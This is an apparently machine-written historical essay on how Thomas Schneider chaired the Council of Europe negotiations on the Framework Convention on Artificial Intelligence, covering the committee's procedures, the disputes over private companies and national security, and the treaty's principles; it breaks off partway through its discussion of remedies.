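# Thomas Schneider and the negotiation of the Council of Europe AI convention

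## Thomas Schneider and the groundwork for an AI treaty, to April 2022

Thomas Schneider is a Swiss diplomat who chaired the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, from April 2022 to September 2024. During that time the committee negotiated the first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. States that ratify it are legally required to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Until then, governments had cooperated on AI almost entirely through soft law, which consists of principles, recommendations and codes that are not legally binding. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the research project ENSURED, cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, the vast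 majority of them non-binding.

### A career in internet governance

Schneider is ambassador and director of international affairs at the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM). The OECD's biographical page, *Thomas Schneider*, dates his work in the field to 2003, when he began coordinating Switzerland's part in the UN World Summit on the Information Society and its follow-up. From 2014 to 2017 he chaired the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. There he negotiated the compromise among governments on the "IANA stewardship transition", which ended US oversight of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, the keeper of the central registries of names and numbers on which the internet depends. ICANN ran IANA under a US government contract. In 2016 the United States let the contract lapse and left oversight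 to ICANN's own community of companies, engineers, user groups and governments, so the governments had to agree on what role they would play.

In both this job and the later one, states with different ideas about public control had to agree on wording for a technology that private companies mostly run.

In December 2017 Schneider organised the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Geneva for the Swiss government. Since 2012 he has been president of the association behind EuroDIG, a European forum on internet policy, and he also became a vice-chair of the OECD's Committee for Digital Economy Policy. At the Council of Europe, he chaired the steering committee on media and the information society in 2018 and 2019. From 2019 to 2021 he sat on the bureau of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which studied whether an AI treaty was needed and feasible, so he helped to steer the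 groundwork he writes about.

### How the Council of Europe makes treaties

The Council of Europe dates from 1949 and has 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU countries belong to it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces. The organisation drafts treaties that each state decides whether to join, but it cannot legislate for its members.

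The Committee of Ministers, where the member governments sit, starts the process by instructing a committee of government representatives to prepare a text. The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, gives an opinion on the draft, and the Committee of Ministers then adopts the treaty and opens it for signature. Signature states an intention to join. Ratification, for which many governments need a vote in parliament, is the later consent to be bound. On AI, according to the Council of Europe, the Assembly also called on the ministers to prepare a binding instrument well before it had a draft to review. Ratification is the weak point of the system because, as CAHAI warned in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), a government that has voted for a convention, or even signed it, has no legal duty to ratify it and cannot be made to act quickly.

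States outside Europe can usually join too, if the Committee of Ministers invites them and the existing parties agree unanimously. The standard example is the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime. It had 64 parties when CAHAI wrote its study in December 2020 and 66 a year later, many of them from outside the organisation. GPPi (2026), the policy institute where Hoxtell works, cites it alongside the data protection treaty Convention 108+ as proof that Council of Europe treaties can reach beyond the continent. The precedent is good evidence that outside states can join an AI treaty but weaker evidence that they will, because a government that joins the Budapest Convention gets foreign help with its own criminal investigations, and a treaty on AI and human rights offers no such obvious benefit.

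### CAHAI's work, 2019 to 2021

The Committee of Ministers set up CAHAI on 11 September 2019. The member states made the formal decisions. Observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan could speak, submit written proposals and sit in working groups, as could international organisations, companies, academics and civil society groups.

CAHAI's feasibility study of December 2020 found no legal vacuum. Human rights law already applied to AI, as it does to any other technology. But most of that law predates the wide use of AI, and the committee listed what it misses:

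- Existing rights are broad, and judges may differ on what they require. A defendant has a right to a fair trial, for example, but it may be unclear whether this includes a right to inspect and challenge evidence that comes from an AI system. CAHAI suggested spelling such things out.
- No existing instrument expressly secured human oversight of AI systems, their technical robustness or an explanation of their results across the board. Convention 108+ covers only personal data. Its protection against automated decisions applies only where a machine decides alone, so a hurried human glance at the result may be enough to defeat it.
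- People whose rights an AI system violates can often go to court. Comparable remedies for damage to an election or to democratic institutions were underdeveloped.

The committee then compared the legal forms that a remedy could take. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would have been the strongest statement of commitment, but it was unsuited to detailed requirements and would have added technical cases to an overloaded court. An update of Convention 108+ could have used existing national data protection authorities, but its scope would have been narrow. The remaining option was a new treaty, either a convention, which typically creates specific rights and obligations, or a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and gives each state wide discretion over how to carry them out. CAHAI acknowledged that individuals cannot rely on a framework convention until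 their own state has legislated. However, more governments might accept one. Overly rigid rules could deter states from joining or, if many did join, hold back useful research.

In the study, CAHAI recommended a mix of binding and non-binding instruments with "a convention or framework convention" at the centre. It left the choice between the two open, though Hoxtell reads the study as making the case for a framework convention.

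A public consultation followed from 30 March to 9 May 2021. It drew 260 responses from institutions, 31 per cent from civil society, 28 per cent from government, 20 per cent from academia and 19 per cent from business. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021), 85 per cent disagreed that self-regulation by companies is sufficient to prevent violations of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Respondents' views on what should replace it depended on the level of risk.

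| Risk posed by the AI system | Ban | Moratorium | Binding law | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High impact, high probability | 28.8% | 10.8% | 51.9% | 5.4% |
| High impact, low probability | 6.9% | 13.5% | 61.2% | 13.5% |
| Low impact, high probability | 4.2% | 4.6% | 57.7% | 28.5% |

Respondents split most sharply over facial recognition in public spaces. 53 per cent wanted to prohibit it, 25 per cent did not, and the rest had no firm view. In their comments, civil society groups used the word "surveillance" almost two hundred times, businesses barely ten times, and the public sector just under twenty. Respondents also disagreed about whether to regulate private companies directly and how strong the treaty's monitoring and enforcement should be, according to Hoxtell.

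The analysis concludes that 74 per cent of stakeholders support a binding instrument. That figure matches the share who thought existing instruments insufficient, but a respondent could think so and still prefer sectoral rules or better guidelines. The table is stronger evidence of support for binding law, since it comes first in every row. Even so, the respondents were institutions that chose to answer, and 234 of the 260 were in Europe, so the results are poor evidence of opinion in the countries outside Europe that CAHAI hoped to attract.

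CAHAI adopted its last paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021), at a meeting that ended on 2 December 2021. CAHAI recommended a "legally binding transversal instrument", meaning one treaty across all sectors, with further instruments for particular fields where needed. The treaty would cover public and private actors and classify AI systems by risk. It would allow a ban or moratorium where a system posed an unacceptable risk and no milder measure would do; CAHAI pointed to some uses of biometrics and to social scoring for access to essential services. People would have a right to human review of public-sector decisions that AI systems make or inform, unless there were overriding legitimate grounds against it. The treaty would not cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes it, and CAHAI left national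 security for later. It also wanted states outside Europe to be able to join easily.

The Committee of Ministers replaced CAHAI with the CAI, which first met in Rome on 4 April 2022, with Schneider as chair. Schneider (2024) summarised its task in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a set of slides for a conference in Luxembourg. The CAI was to draw up a global convention that was based on Council of Europe standards and conducive to innovation. It was to involve all stakeholders, although the drafting later moved into closed meetings of possible signatories. It was also to develop HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Schneider dates the formal mandate to negotiate a binding agreement to June 2022.

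### Binding rules or voluntary ones

That date comes from Schneider's essay *Regulating AI and Digital Technologies*, his fullest account of the reasoning behind the treaty, which the London policy institute Chatham House published in June 2024. Hoxtell cites the essay as "Schneider 2024" for parts of CAHAI's history, so the two accounts are not independent on those points.

In the Luxembourg slides, Schneider listed soft law instruments, including the OECD's 2019 recommendation, UNESCO's of 2021, the Council of Europe's own texts and various industry guidelines, and called them "necessary - but is it sufficient?" CAHAI had already concluded that they were not sufficient. Two consultants had reviewed 116 documents on AI ethics for the committee and found that they agreed on general principles but disagreed sharply on practice. Transparency was the most common principle, yet it was unclear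 whether it meant publishing source code, opening training data to audit or something else. Voluntary codes also depend on the goodwill of those who adopt them. The interests of a company that sells an AI system and of the people it may harm do not always coincide, and according to the Council of Europe study, companies could use self-regulation to avoid mandatory rules. The European Convention on Human Rights also obliges its parties to protect people's rights, and a government cannot meet that duty by pointing to an industry code.

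Schneider compares regulating AI to regulating engines. No country has a single "engine law". Countries have separate rules for the machines that engines power, the people who operate them, and fuel and infrastructure, and they have harmonised air traffic far more closely than road traffic. "It's not the engine; it's the function of the engine," he said in remarks that appear in the ITU's *AI Governance Day*. In his view, a treaty supplies shared principles, and a large body of technical and sectoral norms has to follow. He grants that the analogy is far from perfect. AI systems cross borders almost instantly, anyone can copy them, and they can learn, which is part of his reason for wanting a common international framework. In *Protecting human rights and democracy in the era of AI*, Schneider (2023) rejected calls for a moratorium or ban on AI because "the genie is out of the bottle".

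The engine analogy also gives opponents of a general treaty a good argument. If risk depends on context, regulators could write rules for each context instead. Some respondents to the 2021 consultation argued for sectoral or step-by-step rules, and others thought self-regulation could supplement or even replace binding law. Business and technical groups in particular feared that rigid, uniform rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. CAHAI itself acknowledged that governments and companies can apply soft law at once, revise it quickly and get more parties to accept it. A treaty can take years to negotiate and may never bind the states that matter most.

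CAHAI had a decent reply to the argument for a purely sectoral approach. Developers can repurpose many AI systems from one sector to another, so some safeguards need to apply everywhere. The objection about speed and take-up is harder to answer. The best available answer is a framework convention, which has soft law's flexibility but also some of its weakness, because a state with wide discretion over implementation has committed itself to less.

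### The claim that the treaty creates no new rights

Schneider has said repeatedly that the treaty creates no new substantive human rights. He said in the slides that the purpose was to make sure existing levels of protection also apply to AI, without adding rights or weakening protection in any country. In his 2023 article, he wrote that this aim was in line with CAHAI's feasibility study.

That is only partly right. The study did build on existing rights, but it also considered "clarifying or broadening the scope of existing rights", and one option was a protocol that could contain new ones. In the elements paper, CAHAI warned against duplicating human rights law and wanted to tailor rights to AI only where existing standards fell short. Yet the Council of Europe paper also records that the committee leaned towards giving individuals certain "direct, concrete and positive rights" alongside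 the obligations on states. The word "substantive" matters here, because a right to human review, for instance, is a procedural safeguard that serves older rights such as a fair trial, and could reasonably be called new or not. But Schneider's formula is still more restrictive than the position CAHAI handed over.

In the Chatham House essay, Schneider explains that the treaty applies "each party's existing applicable obligations" to AI. This was clearly useful for diplomacy because the United States and Japan, which are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, could join without taking on the case law of the Strasbourg court. The drawback is that the same article of the treaty may protect a person better in one country than in another.

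## How the treaty was negotiated, 2022 to March 2024

At its first meeting, in Rome from 4 to 6 April 2022, the CAI recommended unanimously that the new instrument be legally binding and open to states outside the Council of Europe. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), the CAI also asked Schneider to write the first draft, which gave him more influence than a chair who only runs the meetings. On 30 June the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to "proceed speedily" and, as EU Monitor reports, to have a draft ready by 15 November 2023. Schneider's "zero draft", a starting text that did not commit any government, is also dated 30 June.

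### The zero draft

The zero draft turned most of CAHAI's ideas into treaty articles. According to the minutes in the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the draft defined some practices that states might prohibit, including certain kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring, and allowed a moratorium or ban on other systems that posed an unacceptable risk. People would have a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system. If a system made or substantially informed a decision affecting their rights, they could find out about it, see the relevant records and ask for a human review. The principles included environmental protection. The minutes refer to "new rights and obligations", which fits badly with Schneider's later emphasis on existing rights, although the new rights were all procedural.

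It is less clear whom the draft would have bound. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published the text in January 2023. Its accompanying *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* describes rules for public-sector systems only. But the minutes mention "additional requirements" for the public sector, which suggests that the other articles also applied outside it.

Most of the later disputes already came up when the CAI discussed the draft in September 2022. Delegations from outside Europe wanted to settle the overall direction first and asked the committee not to look at the treaty only from a European point of view. Some delegations warned against burdening innovation and urged caution about making individual provisions binding. Some suggested concentrating on public authorities. The European Union, whose 27 countries held more than half of the committee's votes, took no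 position.

### The Commission, the United States and the AI Act

The EU was silent because it was still negotiating its own AI law, the AI Act. In August 2022 the European Commission wrote to EU governments telling them not to engage further in the Strasbourg talks, according to a Euractiv report that Statewatch cites. In September the EU delegation said that neither the Commission nor the member states could comment officially on the draft until the Commission had a mandate, though they could ask questions. Hoxtell, whose account rests largely on interviews, writes that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks. Eight civil society organisations protested, according to CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development*.

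In November 2022, EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate for the Union on matters within its exclusive competence, where only the Union may conclude treaties. They reasoned that the convention might affect common EU rules or alter their scope. Hoxtell dates serious negotiation to the spring of 2023, though drafting of the final clauses had begun in January.

The Commission wanted a treaty that did not conflict with the AI Act and that spread the Act's risk-based approach abroad. It also wanted the treaty to bind both companies and public bodies. The Biden administration wanted democracies to agree on how governments should and should not use AI, partly as a tool in its rivalry with China. But Congress had passed no general AI law, and US negotiators did not want to get ahead of it. They therefore favoured broad principles and would accept binding rules only for public bodies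 and contractors acting on their behalf. Hoxtell finds that these two delegations dominated the talks.

The AI Act also gave the EU less reason to hold out for a demanding treaty. EU officials knew that complying with the Act would satisfy the EU's obligations under the convention, and that a looser convention would not weaken the Act. They could therefore accept a less precise treaty in exchange for more signatories without lowering protection at home, although people in countries without such a law would be worse affected.

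Schneider told the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) that the treaty and the EU's AI Act were very different legal instruments. The treaty addresses states, which must then pass or adapt their own laws, whereas the AI Act also places duties directly on companies. In his 2023 article, Schneider expected them to "mutually reinforce each other". By February 2023 the CAI was discussing how the treaty's final clauses would affect relations between EU members, according to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting* (2023). Under the adopted treaty, EU countries apply EU rules among themselves on matters that the treaty covers, as long as this does not undermine its purpose or its full application towards other parties. The AI Act therefore governs relations between France and Germany, while the treaty would govern those between France and Japan if both ratify it.

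Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes raised another concern in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). They wrote that many governments now sent officials with an economic portfolio, who had worked on the AI Act's internal market rules, instead of human rights experts.

### The closed drafting group

According to the minutes, the CAI also decided in September 2022 that a drafting group of potential parties to the treaty would prepare the text and report to the full committee, known as the plenary. The drafting group excluded the civil society groups, companies and academics who had sat in CAHAI's working groups.

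Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had asked for the restriction so that countries' positions would not become public. Its anonymous sources said that the CAI had taken no formal decision in September, and that the secretariat, under US pressure, had recorded the proposal in the minutes as a decision. Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes also blamed "non-Member States". The official minutes do not name any country.

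At its meeting of 11 to 13 January 2023, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) confirmed that civil society organisations would be kept out of the drafting group. Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy, had written to Schneider asking to join the group or at least to listen. Four member states supported closer observation. Schneider replied that the CAI had already decided and that only voting members could reopen the matter. They chose not to, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023). The United States had no vote in the CAI, so European governments share the responsibility for excluding the organisations.

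Schneider later gave his reason in *AI regulation*, an article by Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service. "The delegates need an environment they feel comfortable in," he said, because only then can they compromise and convince their governments that they gave everything in the negotiations. Officials who spoke to Hoxtell also cited speed and earlier leaks. At a meeting in February 2023, Schneider called recent breaches of confidentiality unacceptable, and the secretariat raised the classification of documents from "restricted" to "confidential". As a result, observers could not easily consult their own members about a draft. However, the CAI also decided at that meeting to publish the revised zero draft of 6 January.

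Schneider's other defence was that observers could still propose wording. In January 2023 he promised a plenary before and after every drafting meeting, and said he would welcome text proposals up to and during the next plenary. But in June the CAI scheduled informal drafting meetings for the rest of the year, and between then and late October observers could send written comments but had no plenary at which to argue for them, though Schneider and the committee's bureau met them on 4 October. In December the CAI held the drafting session before the plenary so that observers could discuss the latest text, which they received the day before. By January 2024 Schneider was asking all delegations to stop making new proposals and look for compromises, according to the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024).

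Observers did have some effect. Hoxtell credits civil society with the article that requires risk and impact assessments, and officials told him that civil society's arguments had influenced their positions. But observers could comment on compromises only after governments had reached them, and some participants told Swissinfo that this procedure made it impossible for NGOs to correct them.

Rotenberg called the exclusion a "red flag" and "a bad start". He and his co-authors pointed out that civil society had taken part in drafting Convention 108+, the modernised data protection convention. Swissinfo dates that precedent to January 1981, but that is when the original Convention 108 opened for signature, and the modernised version is from 2018. The later date helps Rotenberg's case because it makes the open procedure a recent practice of the Council of Europe. He and his co-authors thought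 the CAI had instead followed the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The United States has joined the Budapest Convention but not the data protection convention, so a committee that wanted it to sign had some reason to prefer the Budapest model, though the two treaties differ in much more than how governments drafted them.

### ChatGPT and the calls for a moratorium

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the date of the zero draft. In April 2023 the CAI discussed the new generative tools and, according to the Council of Europe's *5th Plenary Meeting* (2023), ordered a public statement about its work. The statement, which the CAI adopted in June, does not mention generative AI.

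At the June plenary some delegations said the treaty had to take account of large language models, according to the Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting* (2023). Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation with observer status, asked for new fundamental principles because such systems can manipulate and deceive people without their knowledge. The minutes of later plenaries contain no proposal specific to language models. The closest is a suggestion in December 2023 that states be obliged to terminate AI systems "if human control was no longer possible", but this is not in the adopted text.

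Generative AI therefore seems to have changed the publicity around the treaty more than its contents, partly because the drafters wanted principles that would apply to any technology. A chapter on chatbots would soon have become outdated. Schneider's article treats ChatGPT and Google's Bard as one example of AI among many. He expected algorithms to change society because they perform many tasks more efficiently than humans, though he did not think they were truly more intelligent. He worried about their use in courts, public administration and elections, and said the treaty would contain binding obligations to protect people against deepfakes, microtargeting and other manipulation.

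Schneider took the concerns behind the calls for a general moratorium seriously, but he thought it was more realistic to regulate how AI was used, since the technology already existed. This is a good argument against a ban on AI itself. It is weaker against the best-known proposal of that spring, an open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, because a pause in new training does not require anyone to undo what already exists. Schneider also did not oppose every moratorium, and his own drafts let states suspend or ban particular uses.

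### From the first draft to the last

| Text | Prepared by | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 30 June 2022 | Chair and secretariat | Defines practices that states might prohibit; individual procedural rights; environmental protection |
| Revised zero draft, 6 January 2023 | Chair and secretariat | Article on health and the environment; possible moratoria and bans |
| Consolidated working draft, July 2023 | Chair and secretariat | Provisionally agreed articles beside the chair's own proposals; no article on health or the environment |
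| Second-reading draft, 18 December 2023 | Committee | Alternative versions of the scope; some duties only to "seek to ensure" a result |
| Approved draft, 14 March 2024 | Committee | No list of prohibited practices |

The treaty became less ambitious during the negotiations. In October 2023 some delegations tried to restore the article on health and the environment, according to the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023). In the end, the environment was covered mainly in the explanatory report that accompanies the treaty. In December the committee discussed whether the phrase "seek to ensure" was strong enough. A state that must only seek to ensure a result can fail to achieve it without breaking the treaty, unlike a state that must ensure it. Delegations also asked whether the phrase "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system" left governments too much leeway, according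 to the Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023).

Hoxtell reports that private-sector attendance at plenaries dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft, by which time businesses expected the treaty to cause them little trouble.

Schneider nevertheless told ANSA in February 2024 that the treaty would send a "clear signal" against practices that undermine democracy. ANSA reported this as a call for a global ban on practices ranging from amplifying disinformation to mass surveillance. By then the text did not define such practices and left each state to decide whether to ban them, so the treaty could send a political signal but did not contain the ban that readers of the report might have expected.

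### The case for a global treaty

Schneider defended a looser text mainly on the grounds that it would attract more countries. He told Swissinfo that "if we consider only what's good for Europe", other countries would not want to sign, so the drafters had to take account of other cultures and legal systems. Without the states with the largest AI industries, Europe would remain a "closed club". Jan Kleijssen, then the Council of Europe's director for the information society, had also made a geopolitical argument to the CAI in 2022, warning that undemocratic states might otherwise set the world's standards.

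Schneider said that a global approach was part of his mandate. Swissinfo objected that the terms of reference called for "a global view of the subject" and inclusive consultation, not for as many signatories as possible. Swissinfo is right about the wording, and opening a treaty to all countries does not require drafting it to suit them all.

The goal of broad participation did not originate with Schneider. The CAI had voted unanimously in Rome for a treaty open to non-members, and Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain, five other EU countries and the Commission among those who preferred broad participation to an ambitious text with few signatories. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined the talks as observers in October 2023, and Australia followed in December. The main disagreement was over how much to give up for how many signatures, and the mandate contained no guidance on that.

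### The charge of partiality

In early 2024 Euractiv, as quoted by Swissinfo, cited sources who said that Schneider, as chair, and the secretariat "were not neutral throughout the negotiations". The sources said they had promoted the arguments of the United States and other observer countries and set aside opposing ones. Euractiv also suggested that Switzerland could benefit from a diplomatic success, because its former interior minister Alain Berset was a candidate for secretary general of the Council of Europe. Schneider dismissed this, saying he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years.

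Schneider answered the main charge by saying, "All sides accuse me of not giving their position enough attention." He described himself as a moderator and service provider who was not allowed to express an opinion. He said that when in doubt he included a proposed amendment, even if he was sure it would not win a majority. Some participants defended him to Swissinfo as a realist with a difficult job.

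His answer is reasonable but does not settle the matter. A chair can annoy every side and still favour one, and "service provider" understates his role, since he wrote the zero draft and put his own proposals into the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023). His position was also awkward because he headed both the committee and the Swiss delegation at the Rome meeting, and Switzerland later sided with the United States on the treatment of private companies. But the evidence of bias comes from anonymous participants who were losing the dispute, and the EU's willingness to accept a less detailed treaty in return for wider membership explains much of the outcome even if the chair was impartial. The public record does not show that he suppressed anyone's proposal.

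### Agreement in March 2024

The January 2024 plenary ended in stalemate over whether the treaty should bind private companies. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if it did, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The drafting group met again online in February, and the last round opened in Strasbourg on 11 March. Schneider asked the delegations for flexibility, citing "mounting pressures on human rights and democracy globally".

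The CAI approved the draft on 14 March 2024 and sent it to the Committee of Ministers for adoption. A few paragraphs of the explanatory report were still open, and members settled them in writing. Before the meeting closed, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions read out a statement of concern about the contents of the treaty and the way the CAI had examined it, according to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024). Rotenberg's centre joined the statement, and Equinet (2024), a network of 48 public equality authorities from 38 European states, joined it in part. Those authorities are among the bodies that would have to help put the treaty into practice.

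## What the 2024 text settled on companies, security and rights

The Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention, which has 36 articles, on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The explanatory report gives the drafters' reasons and examples but is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), so a safeguard that appears only in the report does not bind any state.

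### Private companies

By early 2024 the drafting group had two models for private companies, according to Swissinfo. Under the opt-out model, the treaty would cover public bodies and companies, but a state could exempt companies for a time, with a review after a few years. Under the opt-in model, the treaty would cover only public bodies unless a state chose to extend it to companies. States that did not extend it could instead "seek to ensure" that adequate measures for companies were in place, a commitment nobody could enforce. The EU and civil society groups backed the opt-out model. The United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the Swiss delegation backed the opt-in model.

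Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom argued that such conventions traditionally protect citizens against the state, not against private individuals. Marc Rotenberg called this view outdated, arguing that with AI, private companies pose the greatest threat. The countries' argument is also legally incomplete because, as the drafters note, states must protect people's rights as well as respect them.

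The political argument for the opt-in model was stronger, because the United States would not sign without it. US lobby groups had written to Secretary of State Antony Blinken in January 2024 to oppose binding standards for private industry. As Hoxtell points out, the model also spared Washington the embarrassment of openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

Article 3(1) settles the dispute by requiring each Party to apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, while allowing more flexibility for other private actors. For the latter, a Party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the principles, remedies and risk management duties, or by taking "other appropriate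 measures". It may change its declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, merely acknowledging the risks is not enough, but a state does not necessarily need new legislation and may use voluntary measures.

Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in model prevailed and credits the European Commission with the compulsory declaration. This is broadly right, because each party can choose whether to apply the treaty fully to companies. But parties must still address risks from companies, a firmer duty than the earlier "seek to ensure", so Hoxtell goes too far in writing elsewhere that the treaty "excludes" private-sector applications. Patrick Penninckx, who headed the Council of Europe's digital governance department, overstated the treaty's reach when he told technology companies in May 2024 that it "applies to both public and private sectors". Schneider was more accurate in his Luxembourg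 slides, where he wrote that the treaty addresses risks from both, "but in different ways and with a lot of flexibility".

Only three of the 21 signatories had filed a declaration on companies by October 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. The others, including the United States and Switzerland, can wait until they ratify. To see the difference between the three, suppose that a private bank uses an AI system to refuse a customer a loan:

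- **Norway** declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. If the system significantly affects the customer's human rights, Norway must make sure that she can get enough information to contest the refusal and can complain to an authority.
- **The EU** declared that it will apply the same chapters through the AI Act, and noted that other EU law may contribute. The customer therefore has whatever protection EU law gives her. The declaration turns that protection into a commitment to other Parties but does not place a new duty on the bank.
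- **Ukraine** declared that it will take "other appropriate measures" and did not name any. It must still do something about the risks from the bank's system, but a voluntary code might be enough.

Norway and Ukraine had signed but not ratified, so the treaty did not yet bind them to any of this.

In its opinion on the draft, the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged all member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratified. Ukraine, a member state, chose the separate treatment a year later. Other governments cannot tell from its declaration what it has promised, though this does not show that Ukraine will regulate companies weakly.

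### Security, defence and research

The treaty has three further exclusions, with different conditions.

| Exclusion | What a state may leave out | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| National security, Article 3(2) | Activities related to protecting its national security interests, whoever carries them out | They must be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions and processes |
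| Research and development, Article 3(3) | Work on AI systems that are not yet available for use | The exclusion does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence, Article 3(4) | All matters relating to national defence | None in the treaty, though other international law still applies |

The research exclusion is the least troubling. Civil society groups had wanted firm duties from the earliest stage of development, while most governments feared that these would stifle research. Under the compromise, a laboratory can experiment freely until its tests might affect people's rights. Once a system is available for use, its design and development must in principle comply with the treaty too, so a developer cannot defend a harmful design by saying it dates from the research stage. At a session Schneider chaired in December 2024, the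 British official Mauricio Gibson said that the provision does not exclude "all and every single form of research", according to Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024).

National security was far more contentious. AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI*, a press release from before the last round of talks, warned that the vague term could cover face recognition in public spaces, AI at borders and the scanning of social media profiles. ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to Council of Europe AI Convention negotiators* rejected any "blanket" exemption for security and defence. When ANSA asked Schneider about the issue in February 2024, he was non-committal, calling such exemptions "sensitive but sometimes necessary - even in democratic societies".

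The United States agreed with the critics on national security. Hoxtell reports that US officials wanted the treaty to cover it, so that a government that disregards human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on its security services. The EU could not agree because its member states keep control of their own national security and had not given the Commission a mandate to negotiate on it.

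The final wording is narrower than a blanket exemption. The drafters explain that the treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and covers dual-use systems when an agency uses them for purposes other than national security. Security activities that interfere with human rights must still have a basis in law and, where the state's human rights obligations require it, be necessary and proportionate. The exemption removes the treaty's own requirements, such as risk assessments, documentation and notice to the people affected. AlgorithmWatch's concern therefore remains serious, because a government can avoid those duties by labeling a face recognition system a security measure, and no international body can overrule the label.

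Schneider's remark is also only a partial defence. A treaty can cover security work even though democracies need to keep some of it secret. The European Convention on Human Rights covers national security and lets states restrict certain rights to protect it, if they can justify the restriction. The AI convention's drafters cite it as an example of a treaty with national security in its scope.

### Definition and principles

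The treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These can be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, and they can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The drafters took the definition from the OECD, which had revised it on 8 November 2023, because they wanted governments to use the same terms, as businesses had also asked. The definition covers chatbots and fraud detectors, but not simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people. A state may make the definition more precise in its own law but may not narrow it.

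The obligations cover a system's whole lifecycle, from planning to retirement. Their strength varies with the verbs:

- States must take measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
- They must *ensure* adequate transparency and oversight, accountability for harm, and the protection of privacy and personal data.
- On equality, they must act "with a view to ensuring" that AI respects the ban on discrimination, and they undertake to adopt or keep measures aimed at overcoming inequalities.
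- On reliability, they must take measures "as appropriate" to promote it.

Under Article 6, each state carries out these principles in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system. The PACE committee that examined the draft was satisfied that it reflected most of the ethical principles the Assembly had endorsed.

Article 5, on democracy, is softer, requiring states to take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. States must also seek to protect fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. The drafters acknowledged that "democratic institutions and processes" has no agreed definition. PACE wanted states to interpret the phrase in line with the standards of the Strasbourg court and the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's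 constitutional law advisers, but the treaty does not require this.

The treaty partly fulfils Schneider's 2023 promise of protection against deepfakes and microtargeting. Transparency measures must include ways to identify AI-generated content, and the drafters suggest labels and watermarks. But the articles do not mention microtargeting, and the drafters add that Article 5 does not change existing standards on freedom of expression, including those on political advertising.

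The last principle is safe innovation. Article 13 calls on states to enable, as appropriate, "controlled environments", usually called regulatory sandboxes, in which developers can test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Developers can find faults before the public is exposed to them, and regulators learn where their rules do not fit. The drafters also mention no-action letters, in which a regulator tells a company how it will treat a new product. Because the article only calls on states to act, a government without a sandbox is unlikely to be in breach.

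### A refused benefit

The drafters give the distribution of welfare benefits as an example of a risky use. If a city's welfare office uses an AI system to assess applications and refuses a woman housing support, the treaty applies in full because the city is a public authority. It would also apply if the city had hired a company to assess her application. But it would not apply if the software only followed a formula that officials had written, even if the formula were unfair.

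The state's duties begin before the woman applies to the welfare office. Article 16 requires it to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose. The measures must take account of how severe and likely the harm is and, where appropriate, of the views of people whose rights are at stake. They must also include documentation, continued monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. A good assessment might find, for example, that the system learned from old decisions that had disadvantaged single mothers. The state may decide whether the welfare office must carry out the assessment itself or a regulator sorts systems into risk categories. If the woman applies through a chatbot, the state must "seek to ensure" that she knows it is not a person.

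After the refusal she needs a remedy, and here Articles 14 and 15 contain several conditions:

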